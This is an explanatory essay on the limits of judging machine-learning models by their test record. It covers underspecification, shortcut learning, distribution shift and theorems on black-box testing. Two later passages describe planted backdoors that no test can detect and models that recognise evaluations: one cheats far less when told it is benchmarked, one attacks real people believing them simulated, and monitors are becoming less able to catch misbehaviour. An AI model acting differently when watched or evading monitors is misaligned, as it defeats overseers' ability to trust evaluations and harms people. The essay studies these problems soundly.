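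The parameters' starting values determine which of these models the hospital gets. The usual algorithm changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. Here both parameters have the same effect, so each step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Suppose training stops when their sum reaches 8. A run that starts with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1 ends with 6 and 2, and a run that starts with −1 and 3 ends with 2 and 6. Both models give a 98% risk to patients with both signs and 2% to patients with neither, but for a patient with fast breathing alone, one gives 88% and the other 12%.

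This is underspecification, in which training and testing leave open which of several differently behaving models one gets. The statistician Leo Breiman described the underlying problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now call a set of near-equally good models a Rashomon set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, give a general definition. Two models *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every measure of performance that the developer checks. They exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than some tolerance on another measure that matters:

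$$\delta^{P}_i(h_1,h_2) \le \epsilon^{P}_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \delta^{M}(h_1,h_2) > \epsilon^{M}.$$

The models from the hospital's two training runs are equally accurate on the record, but their predictions for a patient with fast breathing alone differ by 76 percentage points.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the problem widely known in machine learning with the experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained many copies of the same model on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting values. They checked that the copies did about equally well on a held-out test. Then they gave the copies stress tests, each for a behaviour that matters in practice but that the held-out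 test did not measure.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies scored 75.9% on held-out photographs, give or take about 0.1 percentage points, but their scores varied widely on corrupted versions of the photographs.

Even on the ordinary photographs, pairs of copies gave different answers 16% of the time. When two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong, so classifiers with error rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> can disagree on any share of cases up to *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>. Two copies with the same error rate of about 24% could therefore disagree on anywhere from none to about 48% of these photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, pairs disagreed 51%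 of the time.

The other tasks gave similar results. Copies of a model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina differed in how well they worked when the camera changed. Copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, differed in their sensitivity to gender, and copies of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records differed in their sensitivity to how doctors behave. Looking back on the study in *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) reports that scores sometimes varied ten times as much on the stress tests as on the held-out tests.

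D'Amour argues that as models have become more accurate, the number of rival models that predict equally well has grown. Developers have raised accuracy by searching ever larger families of models, and larger families contain more ways to score well. One might have hoped for fewer rivals, because a model that predicts nature very well should have to work the way nature does.

Breiman suggested averaging the competing models, and many developers do. Averaging makes the answers more stable and often more accurate. But for the patient with fast breathing alone, one of the hospital's two training runs gives a good answer and the other a bad one, and averaging them gives a 50% risk, which isn't useful. D'Amour and colleagues found that where copies differed a lot on a stress test, their average could do worse than the best single copy.

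There is no general rate for such disagreement, because it varies with how close two scores must be to count as equal and with which cases the models face. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and found that the random seed is only one of many sources of disagreement. Others include developers' choices, often made by habit, about how to clean the data, which features to include and what kind of model to train. Models in a Rashomon set can also differ in their explanations. Several studies in the review found that equally accurate models assigned importance to different features, so a clinician could get a different explanation from each.

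If developers at different companies start from the same popular model or dataset out of habit, their models tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement between differently built models, which Durán and Formanek count as evidence of reliability, is therefore weak evidence when the models share the data or components that caused those mistakes.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Real models also use shortcuts like the nurses' readings. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

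The source of an X-ray was an excellent clue to the diagnosis. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sorting the X-rays by institution alone scored 0.861, and the trained network scored 0.931. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. The corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers to distinguish left from right, were among the regions that influenced it. The first network could therefore have reached its score largely by using such marks, with little information from the lungs.

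Zech and colleagues tested this by changing how useful the shortcut was. They selected X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common at both institutions or ten times as common at one of them. With the tenfold difference, the network did better on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions, but not on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The record improved because the shortcut was more useful, and the held-out test could not reveal this because its X-rays carried the same marks as the training X-rays.

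D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar shortcut in photographs of skin, where a model can use the ink that surgeons put on suspicious spots as a sign of cancer. Although a person can see the ink in the image, in other cases there is no stray mark to find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on records of the board game Othello, and the networks' preferred next moves were legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained a network further to reproduce the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones, but knowing the legal moves is not enough to work out who is winning.

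### Orbits without gravity

The main experiment in the same study concerns planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explained things Kepler's laws did not, such as falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned anything like Newton's law.

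Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

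To find out what lay behind this record, they looked at what the network does when it has too little data. A handful of examples is compatible with a huge number of functions, so the function that a network settles on reveals its inductive bias. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate theory of the world, which determines when two inputs count as the same state.
2. Invent many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
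3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network's bias matches the theory, inputs in the same state will get the same answer, and inputs in different states will often get different ones.

In a simple case, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2. One test gives each position a random label, 0 or 1. After seeing some labelled routes, a network that tracks position should give the same label to every route that ends in the same place. A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal next step, but it scored only 0.48 for treating routes to the same position alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. An LSTM, an older type of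 network, scored 0.78.

For the planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit network did badly on the probe, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then tested it on Newton's law directly. The law makes the force between a planet and its star proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*², where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the correct force, had it predict the force in new cases, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

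$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which does not depend on the distance at all. For comparison, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search, applied to that method's predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

The network probably does not store the five formulas as five laws. A program that searches for a short formula will return one even if its input follows no law, and small changes in the sample can then change the result. The evidence is firmer that the network predicted position very well without learning force in a usable form, although the same force governed every orbit in its training data.

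Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the correct force at ten of those positions, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces. The test shows that the models did not recognise the law in unlabelled data, but it does not show that they were unable to apply it.

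### Two ways to predict the same orbit

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices in how Vafa and colleagues set up the training.

Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and had the network treat each interval as a separate word rather than a number, with its own randomly chosen starting values. Before training, the values for neighbouring intervals were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it represented a circular orbit as four blurred clouds of points, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

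Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers solves that problem, but small errors then build up as the network predicts each position from the ones before, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. With this change, plain numbers gave better predictions than intervals at every training set size they tried.

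The network still did not learn Newton's law, and the remaining cause was how much of the past it could use. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^{3}}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where *r* is the planet's position relative to the sun, *M* the sun's mass and *G* a constant. The planet carries on in a straight line, except that the last term pulls it towards the sun. Two positions are enough for this calculation, but it requires the force. A network that has 100 past positions can avoid the force by fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve.

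Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and looked for force and ellipse among their internal values. In a network limited to two positions, a weighted sum of those values reproduced the force almost exactly (*R*² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In a network with 100 positions, such a sum reproduced the ellipse better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9).

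The reply shows that the failure was not inherent in transformers. It also makes the underspecification clearer, because the same data produced a Newtonian or a Keplerian model depending on a setting that developers often choose for convenience. A developer who chose by past accuracy would have picked the Keplerian network, which predicted more accurately far into the future because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they already knew the physics. They had also made the task easier by giving every sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, as in the earlier study, two positions would not have determined the force.

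### Taxi routes and detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study by the group that ran the first orbit experiment. The researchers turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, north-east, east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer, trained on the shortest routes between pairs of points, gave a valid route for 99% of new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

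Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why a high share of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A player may choose any column that still has room. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

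They therefore added detours. At each turn, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, with a probability they varied from 0% to 75%, and let the network continue from there.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
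| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined a route. Without detours, the two networks had equally good records.

The network trained on random routes performed much better, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had not learned the map either. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

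Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining that network's internal values. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from those values with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the values to represent a different intersection, one step from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led from that intersection to the destination, which it never did without the change. So the network contained an accurate map and used it to choose turns.

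The network's errors came from mixing up intersections. It stores thousands of them as overlapping patterns. On long trips far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another can take over. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Many mix-ups did not cause an illegal turn, because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same turns.

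The correction does not show that the network trained on shortest routes had a good map. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its internal values. A different fault produced the strange map drawn from the other network's routes, which had looked like evidence of a bad internal map. Different mechanisms can produce the same failures as well as the same successes, so someone who sees only the outputs may try to repair the wrong thing.

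### When rival models do no harm

A hospital manager might object that it doesn't matter which sign the model uses, so long as sick patients have both. If two models give the same answer for every patient who will ever arrive, the choice between them leaves no patient better or worse off. Similarly, an astronomer who only wants to know where a planet will be next year has no reason to object to a model that fits ellipses, and has some reason to prefer it.

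This argument requires the models to agree case by case, which equal scores do not guarantee. If the ResNet-50 copies were used to decide loan applications, the outcome would depend on the seed for about one applicant in six. Very accurate models can disagree less often. If each of two hospital models is wrong about at most 0.3% of patients, they can disagree about at most 0.6% of patients from the same source, or up to 300 patients a year in a hospital with 50,000 annual admissions. For an alarm that supplements the nurses' own checks, the hospital might reasonably accept that much disagreement and not worry about which model it has.

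That limit applies only while the mix of patients stays the same, and adopting the model may change that mix. Once nurses trust the alarm, they may stop taking extra readings from patients who worry them, because the software is already monitoring those patients. The readings model would then fail because its success had changed how nurses take readings, while the breathing model would be unaffected.

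The objection also fails if anyone uses the model for more than its answers. A doctor who uses the readings model to find out what is wrong with a patient will learn only that nurses have been visiting often, and stopping the visits would not help the patient recover. The orbit network likewise did well until someone used it to predict force.

The manager is right if the hospital needs only the answers, few patients have one sign without the other, and something keeps such patients rare. D'Amour recommends that developers respond to rival models by stating their requirements more precisely, for example as stress tests, and by collecting data more carefully, not by abandoning machine learning. The hospital could test the model on past patients who had only one of the signs. It could also run several copies of the model and have a doctor look at any patient on whom they disagree. This check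 can be done before the outcome is known, but it will not reveal a shortcut that all the copies have learned.

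## When real use differs from the test

Suppose the hospital's model uses how fast patients breathe and not how often nurses visit them. Even then, its record is evidence about next year's patients only if they resemble past patients in the ways that affect its output. A difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift.

Neither a held-out test nor cross-validation can show whether the data in real use will differ from the test data. In cross-validation, developers repeat the held-out test, keeping back a different part of the data each time. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, points out that the cross-validation score may be too optimistic if the distribution of the data changes.

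### Three kinds of shift

Here *x* is a patient's chart and *y* is what happens to the patient. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of chart occurs, P(*x*) | The risk for a given chart, P(*y* given *x*) | A nursing home opens nearby and the wards fill with older patients |
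| Label shift | How often patients deteriorate, P(*y*) | What the charts of each group look like, P(*x* given *y*) | The hospital extends the alarm to wards where few patients deteriorate |
| Concept shift | The risk for a given chart, P(*y* given *x*) | Possibly the charts themselves, P(*x*) | A new drug saves patients who would once have deteriorated |

Covariate shift can change a model's accuracy even if its output for each patient stays the same, just as the mix of cats and dogs changed the image classifier's accuracy. If the hospital's model is right about 99% of younger patients and 90% of those over 80, its accuracy falls from 98.1% when a tenth of patients are over 80 to 93.6% when six in ten are. The hospital can predict this fall by weighting the accuracy for each group by that group's new share of patients, provided the test included enough patients over 80 to measure the model's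 accuracy on them.

Label shift affects how far a nurse can trust an alarm. Suppose the alarm has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who will deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90% of those who won't. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. If π is the share of patients who deteriorate,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

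Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 10% deteriorate, the alarm flags 90 of the 100 who will deteriorate and 90 of the 900 who won't, so half of its alarms are right. On a ward where 1% deteriorate, it flags 9 of the 10 who will deteriorate and 99 of the 990 who won't, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are right. A nurse who learned to take the alarm seriously on the first ward would be wrong to take it as seriously on the second.

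If the hospital knows the second ward's rate of deterioration, it can correct the model's probabilities by multiplying each patient's odds by the second ward's overall odds of deterioration and dividing by the first ward's. A forecast of 50% on the first ward, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11 on the second, or about 8%. This correction is valid only if the shift is purely a label shift, and real shifts often combine several kinds.

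Concept shift is the hardest to notice. The other two kinds of shift usually alter the mix of charts, so the hospital can detect them before it knows any outcomes. When the rate of deterioration falls from 10% to 1%, for example, the share of patients who set off the alarm falls from 18% to about 11%. But if a new drug halves the risk for patients with a given chart, the charts may look the same as before. The hospital can then detect the change only from outcomes, which come too late to help the first patients affected.

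### Google Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis model

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came out a week or two late. Google's researchers compared 50 million common searches with several years of CDC data on the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and built the model from the 45 searches that matched the data best. They tested it on data from 2007 and 2008 that they had not used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is perfect.

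Keevers recounts that Google's flu model was accurate for several years, then suddenly got both the timing and the intensity of outbreaks wrong. David Lazer and colleagues give the standard account in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). They found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 were more than double the CDC's figure. Projecting the CDC's three-week-old numbers forward would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

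Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting further health searches to users, had contributed to the errors in Google Flu Trends. If so, this was a concept shift, because the same volume of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu. They also noted that when researchers choose from 50 million search terms to fit about 1,150 data points, some terms will match by coincidence.

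Keevers recommends testing a model on data from later than its training data, to address changes over time, and on whole groups left out of the training data, such as all the pupils of one school, to address differences between places. Google had already tested its model on later data, because it kept back the most recent data for the test. But such a test only shows how the model performs under changes that have happened so far, and the changes that ruined Google's estimates came afterwards.

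The second failure, which is closer to the hospital's alarm, involved a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company whose software holds patient records, supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported that it scored 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking scale where 0.5 is chance. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that it scored 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and about one in eight of those alarms was right. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed, or 67%.

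It is hard to say how much of the gap was due to distribution shift, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently, and part of the gap may come from that. A clearer case of shift followed in April 2020, when the Michigan hospital switched the alarm off. According to a letter by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Covid-19 had changed the patient population so much that the model was raising spurious alarms.

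In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and changed its definition of sepsis onset, and that it was recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The 67% therefore applies only to the old version. Training on local patients helps with differences between hospitals, but a model trained this way before 2020 would still have had no Covid-19 patients in its training data.

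### When the average looks good at the second hospital

A hospital that buys a model could follow Michigan's example and test it on its own patients first, but an average over those patients can still hide a failure. Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a study by Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They examined a common assumption, known as accuracy on the line, that models keep the same ranking in a new setting, so the best model at one hospital will also be the best at the next.

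Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and measured their accuracy. He then applied them to data from a second setting and used an algorithm to search for cases that the more accurate models tended to get wrong. The model that was best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. With chest X-rays, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second, although they performed well there on average. Models that improved diagnosis overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart, an enlarged central chest cavity, or conditions of the lung lining.

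A model can be less accurate than another on three quarters of patients and still be more accurate on average. Suppose model A is right about all of the first 25 patients and 80% of the other 75, while model B is right about 60% of the first 25 and 82% of the others. Overall, model A is right about 85% of patients and model B about 76.5%.

| | First 25 patients | Other 75 patients | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
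| Model A | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Model B | 60% | 82% | 76.5% |

Model A does much better overall because its lead on the small group outweighs its deficit of two percentage points on the large one. That may be a good trade-off, but it would be a bad one if the 75 had the more dangerous disease.

The MIT researchers blame shortcuts that work in one place and not in another, such as hospital marks on X-rays. They separated out the cases that models most often got wrong so that they wouldn't confuse shortcuts with ordinary difficulty. But they chose the patients after the outcomes were known, and they looked specifically for reversals. The 75% is the largest group in which they could find a reversal, so it isn't an estimate of how many patients a typical change of hospital would harm. A list of the patients on whom to test a model separately is more useful to a hospital, but the hospital can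 draw one up only once it has outcomes of its own.

### Conditions that tests almost never include

Testing group by group requires some patients in each group. Suppose the model fails whenever the blood-pressure field is blank, and this is true of one chart in 100,000. The hospital tests it on 10,000 charts. The probability that none of them has a blank field is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905,$$

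so there is about a 90% chance that the test misses the problem entirely. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such chart, the hospital would need about 300,000, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule.

If blank fields stay that rare, they do little harm. A hospital with 50,000 admissions a year would see one about every two years. But if the hospital merges with a clinic that never records blood pressure, and one chart in ten then has a blank field, the model will fail on 5,000 patients a year. After 10,000 correct answers, the hospital had calculated an upper limit of 0.03% for the failure rate. The calculation was right for the patients it tested, but the true rate after the merger is more than 300 times that limit.

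Conditions like this are common. One example is snow, which is missing from Waymo's record. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the similar case of a self-driving car that was tested in little snow but whose owner drives in snow on most trips. Another example is a chatbot that was tested on hardly any abusive language but whose users send messages that are almost entirely abusive.

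### What a black-box test cannot guarantee

Srivastava turns such examples into theorems about black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. He compares two models, one of which is safe. The other gives the same outputs except when a certain condition holds, and then its outputs are completely different and worse. The condition holds in a fraction ε of test cases and a larger fraction δ of cases in real use. *L* is how much worse the second model does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

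The tester draws *m* cases from the test distribution, looks at the outputs and estimates how often the model will fail in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error of the estimate for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The factor (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> is the probability that the condition never occurs in the test. If it never occurs, the two models produce the same record, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. In the example of the blank fields, ε is one in 100,000, *m* is 10,000, δ is 10% and *L* is 1, which gives an error of at least 2.3 percentage points. The actual error can be larger than this minimum. One model never fails in use and the other fails 10% of the time, so a tester who has seen no blank field and estimates a failure rate of 5% is off by five points whichever model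 is being tested.

This bound depends on the tester passively accepting whatever cases come. Anyone who thinks of snow can go and test the car in snow, and anyone who thinks of blank fields can delete some entries. Srivastava therefore proves a second bound, for testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

To defeat such a tester, the proof scatters the bad inputs at random among all possible inputs, so that no way of choosing test inputs is more likely to find one than any other. But bad inputs scattered this way are as rare in use as in tests, so the model hardly ever fails. With the same numbers, the bound is about 0.0002 percentage points, some 10,000 times smaller than the first, and an error of that size is too small to matter to a hospital.

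An imaginative tester is therefore in a much better position to find an ordinary fault than the first theorem suggests. But a condition can be common in use and still out of that tester's reach if someone keeps it secret. Srivastava uses cryptography to show this, with a model that misbehaves only on inputs made with a secret key. Someone in the setting of use has the key, and no tester with realistic computing power can produce such an input without it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved a related result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that lets them change its answers later, and no efficient black-box test can distinguish that model from one without a backdoor. For some kinds of model, even reading the parameters doesn't help. Both results rest on widely held but unproven assumptions about which calculations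 are hard. They matter much more to a hospital that buys a model from a supplier it has reason to distrust than to one that trained its own.

### What looking inside would add

Srivastava also considers a tester who can examine the model's internal values with a probe, a device that reports whether the condition holds for a given input. The probe can make mistakes. If it correctly reports the condition in a share α<sub>1</sub> of the cases where it holds, and correctly reports its absence in a share α<sub>0</sub> of the others, its quality is γ = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> − 1. To estimate the failure rate in use to within *r*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

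$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

cases from real use and as many from the test. The rarity of the condition in tests no longer appears in the formula. With a probe that is right 90% of the time in both situations, about 62,000 of each would give an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

The theorem assumes the tester has two things besides the probe, and its result depends heavily on both. The first is a sample of cases from real use. If the hospital also knew the outcomes of those cases, it could skip the probe and count the model's mistakes. About 740 cases would then give the same precision, by the inequality used in Srivastava's proof. The probe is useful when the hospital has cases from real use but doesn't yet know their outcomes. The second is knowledge of the probe's accuracy, which would be difficult to measure without examples of the condition.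 A tester who had those examples could simply try them on the model.

The least realistic assumption is that the two models give identical outputs whenever the condition is absent. A car that can't cope with heavy snow will probably drive a little worse in sleet, and a tester may notice. Testers also usually know something about real use. The hospital has last winter's charts and can ask the clinic how it keeps records. Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The bounds show that a clean black-box test cannot by itself guarantee safety against every possible model, but they do not estimate how often a model that passes will fail.

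### Models that can tell a test from real use

If a model responds to whether it is being tested, every test leaves out a condition that is always present in real use, which is that the model is not being tested. This can make a test record misleading, as it did for Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models have come to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

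Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown quickly. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and at 20.6% for a later experimental model. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, also described more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

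A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 partly separates the suspicion from its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal values reviewed transcripts of its tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is narrower than AISI's 96%, which counts any occasion when the model considered that it might be in a test. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the affected choices better or worse, or by how much.

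A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. One of the models, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The researcher spent a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and chose the wording of the line that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The task was also artificial, so neither of Fable 5.2's figures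 is its rate of cheating in real use.

A clean record is weaker evidence if a model cheats less when it recognises a test. A model that cheats in 34% of runs has a 1.6% chance of getting through ten runs without cheating, so ten clean runs would be good evidence that a model cheats less often than that. But if a model cheats in only 7% of runs when it recognises a test, its chance of ten clean runs is 48%, even if it cheats in a third of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests.

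Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a study at OpenAI of six models on long tasks. It compared how they acted when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

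The two experiments measured different behaviour in different models, so they needn't conflict. Together they mean that nobody can correct for models' awareness of being tested by marking every result down by a fixed amount. OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The direction and size of the effect have to be measured for each model and each kind of test. Hobbhahn reported one way to do this, which is to vary how aware models are of being tested. Their covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was reduced and decreased when it was raised.

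Models can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On this advice, a model's belief that it is being tested weakens a good result much more than a bad one, because a model that attacks whatever it believes is simulated is dangerous if those beliefs are unreliable.

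One partial remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, uses people's conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave. This is meant to reduce three problems: tests that miss a kind of failure, tests that aren't typical of real use, and models that recognise tests. But the conversations come from people who were using the old model. If the new one can do more, people will ask it for things nobody asked for before, and the test won't include those requests.

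Developers also monitor models in use, often by having a second language model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. This evidence comes from real use, but it may be getting harder to collect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

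## How bias enters a model and its record

The argument from a good record also assumes that the recorded outcomes are true. The hospital checks its model against outcomes from its own database, which the developers also used to train the model. If those outcomes are systematically wrong, the model has probably learned the error, and the check will count the error as a success.

Suppose 8% of patients over 85 become ill enough to need intensive care, but beds are short and doctors transfer only half of them. The others recover slowly on the ward or die after going home, so they don't meet the hospital's definition of deterioration, and the database shows a rate of 4%. The model learns to give these patients a 4% risk. In the held-out test, 4% of them are recorded as deteriorating, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though the true risk is 8%. A better model that gave them 8% would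 look badly calibrated, and the hospital would reject it.

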